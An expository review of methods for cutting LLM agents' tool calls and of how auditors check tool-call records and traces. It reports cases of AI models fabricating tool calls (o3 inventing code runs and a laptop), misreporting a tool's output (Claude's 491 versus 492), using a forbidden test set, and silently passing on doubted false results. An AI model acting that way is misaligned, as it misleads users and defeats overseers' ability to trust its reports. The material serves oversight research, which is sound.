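Zeng and colleagues penalised tool calls when training models that had already learned to overuse tools. A wrong answer earned −1. A right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 per call, for up to 16 calls, so even with 16 calls it earned 0.2. Averaged over three sets of maths problems, calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.9 points for the 32B model.

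The 7B model lost 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME problems, which might be a sign of suppressed calls on hard tasks, but the set has only 30 problems, so the loss is little more than one problem. Another experiment in the same paper, which varied the number of attempts per problem, raises a bigger doubt. With 32 attempts, as in the main experiment, and a slightly higher sampling temperature, the 7B model still averaged 4.7 calls, compared with 5.1 before. The paper does not explain why the saving almost disappeared.

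Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, let the standard vary with the problem. They assume that each model needs some minimum number of calls for each question, and estimate it as the fewest calls in any right attempt so far. Right answers that use more calls earn less. A simpler version, for training with one attempt at a time, multiplies the reward for a right answer by:

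```
cos( m × π / (2m + c) )
```

Here *m* is the number of calls and *c* sets how lenient the rule is. If *c* is 4, the multiplier is 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one and 0.5 with four. Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer calls with comparable accuracy.

They also report that "tool productivity", the number of right answers divided by the number of calls, rose by up to 215.4%. The ratio is a poor guide to whether a model chooses well, because a model that gets 40 questions right with 10 calls scores 4, while one that gets 80 right with 100 calls scores 0.8.

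### How a charge can teach guessing

A penalty on tool calls can make guessing earn more reward than using the tools. Suppose a question takes six calls to answer properly, and a model that makes them is right 90% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 minus 0.1 per call and a wrong answer earns 0, the model earns 0.4 when it is right and 0.36 on average. If it could guess the answer 40% of the time without any calls, guessing would earn 0.40 on average. Training would then favour guessing, even though accuracy would fall from 90% to 40%. Guessing would be the correct choice if making six calls really took away 60% of the value of a right answer, but a developer who picked 0.1 only to discourage waste would not want this result.

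Penalizing tool calls in wrong attempts as well is worse. At a penalty of 0.1 per call, a right answer with ten calls would then get the same reward as a wrong answer with none.

Lucky guesses can also distort a standard based on the model's own attempts. If ten attempts at a question skip the tool and each has a 20% chance of being right, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. If one does, the standard for that question becomes zero calls, and every attempt that looked up the answer counts as wasteful.

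In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Wang and colleagues to three sizes of Qwen3.5. After 300 training steps, the 27B model had almost stopped calling tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt. A model has trouble leaving this state because, when none of the attempts in a group uses a tool, comparing them cannot show what reward a call would have earned.

The two smaller models did not collapse, but the effect on the 4B model varied by benchmark. On GAIA, a benchmark of long research tasks, it kept its success rate while making half as many calls. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each take several lookups, its success rate fell from 47.2% to 33.6%. A developer who had checked only GAIA would have missed this drop.

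Ye and colleagues were testing a rival method that they had to rebuild from its description, but other researchers report similar problems. *AdaTIR* (2026), which scales the penalty for tool calls to the problem's difficulty, attributes accuracy losses of up to 14.2% to the same rival method. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that aggressive penalties can make training unstable, and that a small fixed limit on calls can cut off attempts that were heading toward a right answer.

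### Budgets fixed in advance

The method that Ye and colleagues propose sets a budget for each training task before training begins, so the standard cannot drift towards zero. A language model reads a successful run, reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence that those steps have to find. Without the optional effort setting, a right answer then earns:

```
cost   = calls / budget + share of the evidence not found
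reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − cost)
```

The tanh function levels off at both ends, which keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5. Repeated calls count twice. With a budget of four calls, a right answer earns 1.23 if the agent finds all the evidence in two calls, and 0.62 if it takes eight different calls. A right answer with no calls earns 1.00 because the agent has found none of the evidence. A wrong answer earns nothing if the agent made no calls, and a little if it found some evidence.

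A tag in the prompt sets whether the model should aim for low or high effort, and training penalizes tool calls more heavily when the tag is "low". On GAIA, with the low tag, the 27B model's calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per question and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. The 9B model's calls fell from 8.3 to 3.4 with almost no change in success.

The 9B model did worse on the four sets of questions that Ye and colleagues had held back. With the low tag, its success on one of them, 2Wiki, fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. Most of these questions take only two lookups, so there were fewer unnecessary calls to remove. Even on GAIA, 21% of the calls the 9B model no longer made had been necessary, according to a language model that labelled each call.

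### Separate scores for accuracy and efficiency

A single reward that mixes accuracy and efficiency is hard to tune, because the effect of the penalty for calls depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose each call lowers the reward by 0.001. In the group of two right and two wrong attempts, the right attempts get advantages of about +1.004 and +0.996, so the penalty has almost no effect. If instead all four attempts are right, one with no calls and three with four calls each, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. Dividing these differences by their tiny standard deviation magnifies them. The attempt with no calls gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as with a penalty of 0.1 per call.

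Some training methods, including DAPO, discard a problem's group of attempts when all of them are right. The model then learns to make fewer tool calls only from problems that it sometimes gets wrong. This can still reduce calls on easier problems, since Zeng and colleagues trained a 7B model with DAPO and its calls on GSM8K fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per question.

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) score accuracy and efficiency separately. The team, mostly from Alibaba, trained Metis, an 8B model that answers questions about images and can run code or search. The training software computes one advantage for accuracy across all attempts and another for efficiency across only the correct ones. A correct attempt with *T* tool calls gets an efficiency score of 1 / (*T* + 1). The software then adds the two training signals, giving efficiency a weight of 0.15.

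| Attempt | Accuracy advantage | Efficiency advantage | Weighted sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, no calls | +1 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Right, four calls | +1 | −1 | +0.85 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Wrong attempts get no credit for skipping a tool. If all four attempts are right, as in the earlier example, the combined signal is only +0.26 for the attempt with no calls and −0.09 for each of the others, so the weight limits how strongly training discourages calls. When fewer than two attempts are right, the efficiency signal disappears. The model therefore learns mostly to answer correctly at first, and learns to make fewer tool calls later.

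Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with accuracy-only training to 2% with their training method. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks in their comparison of weights, for example from 51.0% to 54.1% on questions that require reasoning about charts.

A weight of 0.20 gave lower accuracy than 0.15 on all five, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the model avoiding tools it needed. The 0.20 weight still beat accuracy-only training on four of them. Yan and colleagues report only one score per setting, so part of the difference between 0.15 and 0.20 may be chance. They also don't compare against a model trained with a mixed reward on the same data, so the results support adding an efficiency signal but don't show how much separating the two signals helps.

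### Training on examples and preferences

Supervised training gives the model examples to learn from instead of scoring its attempts. *SMART* uses examples that mark which steps need a tool and which the model can do from its own knowledge.

Such examples have to fit the model that learns from them. Yan and colleagues found that many existing collections came from weaker models, which had used tools for questions that a newer model can answer alone. They removed every example that their base model solved without tools in all eight attempts. They also found examples in which the code was broken but the recorded output was correct, or in which the model ignored an error message and still gave the right answer. A model trained on these could learn to call a tool and ignore the result.

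Sun and colleagues tested whether matching the training examples to the model is enough. For each of 900 tasks, the example was a direct answer if the model could solve the task alone and a full run with tools if it could not. Accuracy improved by two to three points in all three models they trained. Calls fell by 18% for Qwen3-1.7B but rose slightly for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made 1.00 calls per task, up from 0.94 before training.

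One possible reason is that this kind of training teaches the model to reproduce every token of an example, and only a few of those tokens involve the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. Sun and colleagues caution that other training methods might do better.

Preference training can teach models to call tools less often. Zeng and colleagues paired attempts at the same GSM8K question, one that reached the right answer with at most one call and one that made many calls. They then trained models to make the first more likely relative to the second. Calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which earlier reinforcement learning had taught to use Python heavily, but by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B.

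The pairs came only from grade-school problems, and the results on competition problems were mixed. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. Each change is two or three problems, so neither is strong evidence of harm or benefit. ReTool-32B improved on both exams.

Training a model to prefer fewer tool calls cannot correct underuse. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) describes preference training aimed at both underuse and overuse.

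### Steering with a probe

Sun and colleagues also built Probe&Prefill, a method that doesn't change the model's weights. Before the model writes anything, their linear probe estimates from its activations whether it needs a tool. The harness then starts the model's response with a short sentence stating either that the model needs a tool or that it can manage without one, and the model continues from there. This adds less than a millisecond per task.

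With the standard threshold, the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Telling the models that tools were expensive saved about as many calls but cost five times as much accuracy:

| Tasks | Calls saved per task, "expensive" | Accuracy lost | Calls saved per task, probe | Accuracy lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 0.55 | 6.3 points | 0.66 | 1.1 points |
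| Medium | 0.47 | 7.9 points | 0.54 | 3.4 points |
| Hard | 0.35 | 11.1 points | 0.24 | 0.8 points |
| All | 0.46 | 8.4 points | 0.48 | 1.7 points |

The probe removed more calls from easy tasks than from hard ones, as a calibrated model would. It also worked better than asking the model whether it needed a tool. Qwen3-4B got 90.4% of tasks right when Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the opening sentence, compared with 87.1% when they used the model's answer. Both methods averaged 0.76 calls per task.

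The averages combine very different results from individual models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The opening sentence had little effect on the larger Llama, which made between 2,800 and 3,000 calls whatever the threshold. Sun and colleagues could control its calls by starting the response in the exact format of a call or an answer, but its accuracy then fell from 79.0% at the most permissive threshold to 33.9% at the strictest.

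Steering can also correct underuse of tools. On tasks that chain three steps, steering with a probe trained on such tasks raised Llama-3.3-70B's tool calls by 82% and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%.

Sun and colleagues then tried the method on six sets of search questions, after training a new probe on half of each set. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's searches fell from 802 to 404 for 250 questions, and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. They picked the best threshold for each set using the test results, which makes the method look better than it is. Telling the model that it had to use the tool also reduced searches, to 367, with no loss of accuracy. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from fewer repeat searches per question rather than better decisions about when to search.

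### Choosing calls under a budget

Wu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model was to need help with a task. When there weren't enough calls for every task, they gave the available calls to the tasks with the highest estimates.

This improved the factual accuracy of five of the six open models by 0.02 to 0.05, and left the sixth unchanged, when the task was to describe 500 names with enough searches for 40% of them. Part of the advantage comes from seeing all the tasks before choosing, which the models could not do.

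The method can fail because a model may need help with a problem but not benefit from a tool call. On the large-number problems of GSM-Hard, Mistral 3.1 chose to use the calculator 5% of the time and scored 0.51. When the estimator decided instead, the model used the calculator 43% of the time and its score fell to 0.43. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether a call would help, but these were less reliable.

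### What the objectives leave out

The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way to balance task success against resource use. Nearly all the methods here seek the same balance, either by rewarding right answers and discouraging calls or by using a limited number of calls where they should raise accuracy most. None of them rewards a call for letting someone else check the answer.

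The budget method of Ye and colleagues comes closest, because it rewards a correct answer more when the tool results contain the evidence for it. They added this feature to stop the model from abandoning tools, but the extra reward depends on what the tools returned, not on whether the model used it. The feature also didn't lead to more calls, since the 9B model made 3.4 calls per question on GAIA with the penalty for missing evidence and 4.0 without it.

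How much an auditor loses when a model makes fewer tool calls depends on which calls it drops. Of the calls the 9B model stopped making, 58% were repeats, and dropping them probably makes a trace easier to read. But if a model multiplies two numbers itself instead of sending them to Python, the trace no longer contains a product calculated by independent software. Wang and colleagues see this shift to internal computation as progress, because they think heavy use of tools keeps a model from developing its own reasoning.

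Their measure penalizes only tool calls, not internal computation. A model therefore earns a higher reward whether it replaces a call with a page of written reasoning or with computation in its activations that produces no text. Call counts and accuracy don't distinguish between the two, though only the first leaves any working to read. A developer who wants a record that others can check would have to reward it separately, because a penalty on calls discourages the model from leaving one.

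## What a tool call records and what an auditor can check

Before researchers tried to reduce how often models call tools, some had moved all of a problem's calculation into a tool. The model wrote a program, separate software ran it, and anyone could read the program to see how it produced the answer.

### Reasoning written as a program

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had a model write Python programs for maths word problems instead of solving them itself. In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. A program to work out what she has left could be:

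```
money = 23
spent = 5 * 3
answer = money - spent
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 8, which becomes the final answer without going back to the model.

The main aim was accuracy. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, got 72.0% of GSM8K questions right with programs and 65.6% with a chain of thought. On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, it got 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with a chain of thought. The researchers also compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought answers, where each pair answered the same question with small and then large numbers. In 16 pairs the written steps were almost identical, which suggests that the model had a sound plan but got the arithmetic wrong.

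*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) divides the work in the same way to get a more trustworthy explanation. The model translates the question into a formal program, and a deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, computes the answer. The program therefore shows how the solver reached the answer, whereas a chain of thought may not show how the network reached its answer.

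This guarantee covers only the execution. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the method to logic problems, describes the reasoning as faithful if the model has formulated the problem correctly. The answer follows from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, but it then answers a different question from the one asked.

In another of Gao and colleagues' problems, the task is to count the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs, tables and fridges. The program adds up the potatoes, onions and so on, and returns 7. The interpreter does the addition, but the model has to pick out the vegetables before any code runs. A reader can see from the program which items the model counted, and can disagree with the choice, but can't see why the model made it.

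Most agents also lack the guarantee at the last step, because the model writes the final answer itself.

### The fields of a record

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for March revenue after refunds, and the agent replies that it was $1,700. An auditor, someone who checks the run afterwards, would ideally have a record like this of the call behind the answer:

| Field | In this example | What an auditor can learn from it |
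|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Call 3 of run 58 | Which result belongs to which request, and what came before |
| Tool name | Python | What kind of action the agent took |
| Full arguments, including code | Three lines of code | What the agent actually computed |
| Output | 1700, no errors | What the model had received when it answered |
| Time | 2 April 2026, 09:14 | Which version of the data the agent could have used |
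| Identity | Reporting agent, for the sales manager | Who asked for the work and which agent did it |
| Permission | May read payments but not change them | Whether the agent had the right to make the call |
| Policy decision | Allowed automatically | Whether a rule or a person approved the call before it ran |
| Software version | Python 3.13, payments database version 8 | Whether a rerun uses the same software |

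Providers supply some of these fields. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* shows that the company's interface returns an identifier, the tool's name, its input and a field showing whether the model called the tool directly or from a script. When code runs, the interface also returns the printed output, any error messages and a return code showing whether the program ran successfully. Developers have to record for themselves who asked for the work and which rule allowed it.

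The record of a tool call should come from the software that runs the tool, because a model can write a call that never runs. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied a harness that accepted the final answer and skipped the call whenever a model wrote both in the same response. A log of the model's text would have shown the call but not that the harness had skipped it.

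### Auditing a revenue total

In the revenue example, the agent ran this code:

```
rows = run_query("SELECT amount FROM payments WHERE month = '2026-03'")
kept = [r["amount"] for r in rows if r["amount"] > 0]
print(sum(kept))
```

The harness also saved the five amounts that the database returned: 400, 250, 900, −900 and 150. The auditor can proceed like this:

1. Rerun the code on the saved amounts. It prints 1700, so the recorded output is genuine.
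2. Compare the code with the manager's request. The second line keeps only amounts above zero, but the database stores refunds as negative amounts, so the code drops them.
3. Remove the condition and run the code again. It prints 800, which means the agent overstated revenue by $900.

The first step, rerunning the code, would not have revealed the error on its own, because faulty code gives the same wrong result again. The auditor found the error by checking the code against the request.

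The answer of $1,700 alone does not reveal the problem. An auditor with access to the database could have calculated the total independently and got $800, but would not have known why the agent's figure was different. With the code, the auditor can also search other runs for the same mistake.

If the agent had put the filter in the database query, the saved amounts would have contained no refunds. The auditor would then have had to notice the condition in the original query and query the database again. In either case, the code doesn't show why the model left the refunds out. The model may have misread the request or assumed that the company kept refunds in another table.

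The code is wrong only because the manager wanted revenue after refunds, so an auditor needs an accurate statement of the task as well as the record. Gurram found that the stored solutions in one benchmark contradicted the agent's instructions in 360 of 945 tasks. Scoring the agents against those solutions would have lowered their measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

Gurram also measured how often checking only the answer misses a fault. In 1,040 runs, 49.4% of answers contained the right values, but only 41.5% also passed a check of the tools, their arguments and any changes they made. So about one in six runs with the right values in the answer had some other fault.

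In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of a real run in which their research agent built a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. The agent's records showed that it had downloaded the test set, despite instructions to avoid it, and had used some of that data. They also showed when the download happened. The researchers restored the last state saved before the download, tightened the restrictions on the agent and reran the later work.

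### What ordinary logs leave out

Developers already use logging tools to find faults and measure delays. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that these logs are often too weak to hold anyone accountable. They imagine a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email, after which the recipient reports that it disclosed private information. To reach a verdict, an auditor needs five kinds of evidence:

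| Dimension | Question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log lists a database call but not the query or the data returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows the email but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
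| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows which agent called a service but not which agent delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could edit the log without leaving a sign |

A missing field can make a question unanswerable, however long the log is. If a rule requires a person to approve every email and the log never records approvals, an auditor can't show whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues therefore include "undecidable" as a third verdict. A company would be wrong to treat the lack of a recorded violation as compliance.

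To protect a log against tampering, software can give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and include the previous entry's hash in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it. A digital signature also lets outsiders verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had any protection of this kind. But a signature shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the software signed it, and the entry may already have been wrong or incomplete by then.

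Some of their evidence for the gap is indirect. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 64% of which involved tool misuse. Insecure software probably produces less trustworthy records, but the scan did not test whether an auditor could reconstruct a run.

Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each call against a policy before the call runs and signs a record of the arguments, output, time and decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents and people that led to it.

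### Calls that an auditor cannot repeat

Rerunning a call works well when the result depends only on the arguments. Gurram repeated 10,396 successful calls to simulated tools of this kind, such as a weather service, and every one returned the recorded result, apart from the dates in forecasts. Several agents were changing the calendar at once, so rerunning did not work for calendar tasks, and Gurram had to rely on the output saved during the original run.

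Like the calendar, most real databases and websites change over time. A search run today may return different pages than it did in March, and the text of a page may have changed. If the harness didn't save what the agent received, the auditor can't tell whether the agent misreported the source or the source changed later.

The developer may not be able to save the text of a web page that the model reads. Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns the query and each page's address and title, but encrypts the page's content. A citation in Claude's answer includes at most 150 characters of the source. An auditor can therefore see which pages the search returned and read short excerpts from those Claude cited, but has to visit a page to check the context.

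When the tool is itself a language model, the record contains a question and a reply, but no program that would explain the reply. Running the call again may give different text, especially if the provider has updated the model. The computation has moved to a second network, so to check it an auditor needs the second model's own trace, including any tools it called. Queen and colleagues' research agent delegates work to other agents this way, and their system stores every request, the resulting report and a snapshot of any code.

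### Scripts that return only a summary

An agent can also make many calls in one step. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls the tools and reads only what the script prints. Anthropic gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. If the model called the tools one at a time, it would have to read thousands of expense items. A script can check them all and print only the names of employees who overspent.

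Developers have a good reason to use this. On a benchmark with 75 tools, it cut the input text they paid for by about 38%, with no loss of accuracy.

An auditor may be able to see intermediate results that the model doesn't. When a script calls a tool that the developer runs, the script pauses while the harness receives the tool's name and arguments and sends back a result. The developer can log each exchange. If the developer saves only what the model read, the trace contains only the script and the summary it returns.

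In another of Anthropic's examples, a script ranks customers by revenue and prints the top five, and Claude reports that they generated $167,500 in total. Someone with only the printed output can confirm that the five figures add up to this amount, but not that they are the five largest. Similarly, in the revenue audit, the auditor could remove the filter and rerun the code on the original data only because the harness had saved all five amounts.

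Even with a complete log, oversight loses something when the model reads only the total, "1700". A model that reads the individual payments might flag the −900 as a possible refund.

Recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool work this way by default. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in February that Claude could write code to filter search results before reading them. The response normally includes the searches made from inside that code, but developers can choose to leave them out, in which case they lose the separate record of each search and the list of pages it found. Anthropic keeps data from the containers that run the code for no more than 30 days, so developers who expect later audits have to store a copy.

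### How well people review long traces

Even a complete record may take too long to read. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports an audit in which two specialists each checked 20 runs of research agents. A run contained about 155 actions and 286 claims on average, and checking it once took an average of 75 to 150 minutes. A company might spend that long on a disputed payment, but not on every task its agents complete.

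People with less time miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent that displays each step. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three of the participants noticed. On a different task, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

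The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a run. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65% but took longer. The study was small and used different tasks for each display, so the exact gap is uncertain. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy list of steps can make people less careful.

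A final study, again with 12 people, tested an interface based on these results. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the original display that the agent was right.

### How well models review them

Developers can have another model read the trace, but long traces are hard for models too. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, May 2025) reported that the best model tested scored only 11% at debugging 148 traces.

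In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models the traces of failed runs and asked them to find the earliest step that had caused the failure. The models picked the right step 41.5% to 52.5% of the time on customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 7.0% to 17.4% of the time on programming tasks, which averaged 120. The three human annotators also agreed less on the longer runs, where their agreement score fell from 0.91 to 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement).

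These tasks differ in more than length, and code may be harder to judge than a conversation. A longer run also has more steps to choose from, and the test gives no credit for choosing a step next to the correct one. However, Qi and colleagues found the same decline with length in two other collections of traces. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest traces, models' ability to find the first error declined more than their ability to judge individual steps.

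One reason is that failed runs contain many mistakes that don't matter. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 errors, or nearly eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the one critical error in each run. A reviewer therefore has to follow each mistake forward to see whether it affected the result. A method that does this step by step raised accuracy on the programming tasks to 24.4%, but it still missed the critical step in about three out of four runs.

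Reviewers do much better with a specific claim to check and a well-organised record. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their agent's final report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find the altered ones. With the full record, it scored an F1 of 0.965, where 1 means flagging every altered claim and no others. With the report alone, it scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the model probably flagged very few.

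The same model did worse with the records of two other research agents. Queen and colleagues examined some of the errors it missed and found that the evidence was usually in the records but hard to find. One report gave data coverage as 58.7% when it was actually 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file with the true number. Another report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

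Queen and colleagues also tested whether an AI auditor helps people. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find planted errors in a research paper produced from the agent's work. Four had the paper and the code, and only 1 of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the agent's full records and an AI auditor they could question about them, and 14 of their 33 reports matched. The difference is large, though the study was small. Because the second group had both the records and the auditor, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

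## Whether the answer depends on the tool's output

An auditor who reruns a tool call and gets the recorded output knows what the tool did, but the agent may have got its answer some other way. Or the answer may rest on an output that was wrong. The trace can mislead in four ways:

| Failure | Example with 4,827 × 9,316 | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated call | The agent claims to have used Python, but no code ran | The harness has no record of the call |
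| Ignored result | Python returns one number and the agent reports another | The result and the answer differ |
| After-the-fact call | The agent settles on an answer, then calls Python anyway | Nothing, because the result and the answer agree |
| Silent failure | Python returns a wrong or empty result without an error, and the agent accepts it | Nothing, unless the auditor recognises the bad result |

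Comparing the answer with the harness's log reveals fabricated calls and ignored results. A call made after the model has already reached its answer leaves the same trace as a useful one, so researchers need an experiment to tell them apart.

### Calls that never ran

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When testers challenged it, the model made up more details, such as the laptop it had supposedly used.

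Later work found similar behaviour in many models and traced much of it to the harness. Gurram counted runs in which an agent reported a tool's result although no tool had run. The rate was zero for two of the 13 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, and reached 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model. These figures are probably too low, because the rule for spotting fabrications missed about a third of the ones a language model flagged.

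In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool, the model had written a call and a final answer together, so the harness skipped the call. With a standard interface for tool calls, Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 93.5% of runs, up from 61%. A harness can prevent many of these skipped calls by stopping the model as soon as it has written a call, though that would not have helped with o3, which had no tool.

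Scoring only the answer can miss the fabrication. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of its ordinary runs, but its answers often mentioned the right city or event, so a crude check for matching words marked 63.4% of them correct. Only 5.6% passed Gurram's stricter check of the whole run.

### Results that the model ignores

The tools in *ToolFailBench* return invented values, which makes it easy to see when a model has ignored them. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result on 0.7% to 5.5% of the tasks that required a tool. Llama-3.1-70B did so on 11.2% and Llama-3.1-8B on 30.4%. Most models therefore use the result once they have it, at least in short tasks.

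Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes in more detail a case where Claude ignored a tool's result. In a test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. The researchers traced which internal features had influenced this number and found that Claude had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output.

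The final number was right, but Claude's account of the tool's output was false. Anthropic found no sign that Claude produced the number with an intention to deceive. However, features associated with deception became active just after Claude wrote it, which the researchers take as evidence that Claude then recognised the discrepancy.

An auditor could notice the mismatch between 491 and 492. If the tool had worked, both numbers would have been 491 and the trace would have looked faultless, even though Claude had computed the answer before calling the tool. It is hard to tell whether such a call affects the answer, because the tool's output and the earlier computation both give the same number.

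### Replacing the tool's output

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a tool by changing what the tool returns:

1. Run the agent until the tool returns its output, such as 44,968,332.
2. Replace the output with a different plausible one, such as 44,986,332, and let the agent continue.
3. Continue again from the same point with the original output, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
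4. Repeat this over many tasks and subtract the rate of chance changes from the rate after a replacement.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 14 models. The adoption rate is how often the false content ended up in the final answer, and the override rate is the same figure for only the tasks the model gets right without the tool.

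| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high rate shows that the model relies on the tool, so the call in the trace really is part of how it reached its answer. It does not show good judgement. The models in the next table can all solve about 93% of the arithmetic problems without running code, but they responded very differently to false results:

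| Model | Adopted, wrong by a factor of up to 2 | Adopted, wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 4.9% | 4.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini accepted large errors almost as often as small ones. Half of the false results also had the wrong sign, which should have made them easier to reject.

A low rate of accepting false results is harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the result and rejected it, or may never have used it. Gemini almost stopped accepting false results when the errors became large, as it would if it compared each result with a rough estimate of its own. Muse Glimmer's rate was low for both sizes of error, so it could be checking every result carefully or ignoring them all. Researchers could find out by giving it correct results for problems it can't solve alone. If it uses those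 results, its accuracy should rise.

Accepting a false search result is often reasonable, because facts change after a model's training. Some of the replacement answers had once been true, such as Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor. But the models also gave up correct answers about facts that never change. Without a search tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey.

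More capable models had the same weakness. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false results. They did so on 33.3% to 40.0% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

Yang and colleagues found runs in which the model questioned a tool's result in its written reasoning, and even gave the correct value, but then passed the false one to the user with no warning. An auditor who reads only the call, the result and the answer would not see that the model had doubted the result. Instructing models to verify results made them adopt false ones less often for all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tools worked properly.

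### Image tools and irrelevant crops

Agents that answer questions about images can crop a picture to see a small object more closely. If none of the crops contains the object, the crops can't have shown the agent what it looks like. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in two open agents on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that GPT-4o judged relevant. For the other correct answers, the agents could still have used the full image or guessed from the answer options.

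A third agent, Thyme, called its image tools in fewer than 10% of runs. It often reasoned about a "cropped image" that it had never made, which is another form of fabricated call.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own agent, CodeV, with rewards for correct answers and for crops that show relevant evidence. The model that judges the crops is given only the question and the tool's output, so CodeV can't earn the crop reward through persuasive reasoning. CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8% of the V* questions correctly, but CodeV gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0% of the questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. On a benchmark with much larger images, CodeV answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, but only 13.3% of its runs had both a correct answer and a relevant crop.

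A relevant crop may still have no effect on the answer. The researchers tested this by replacing every crop with one from a different part of the image:

| Agent | Reasoning changed | Later tool use changed | Answer changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 28.3% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepEyes | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| CodeV | 82.7% | 44.5% | 8.9% |

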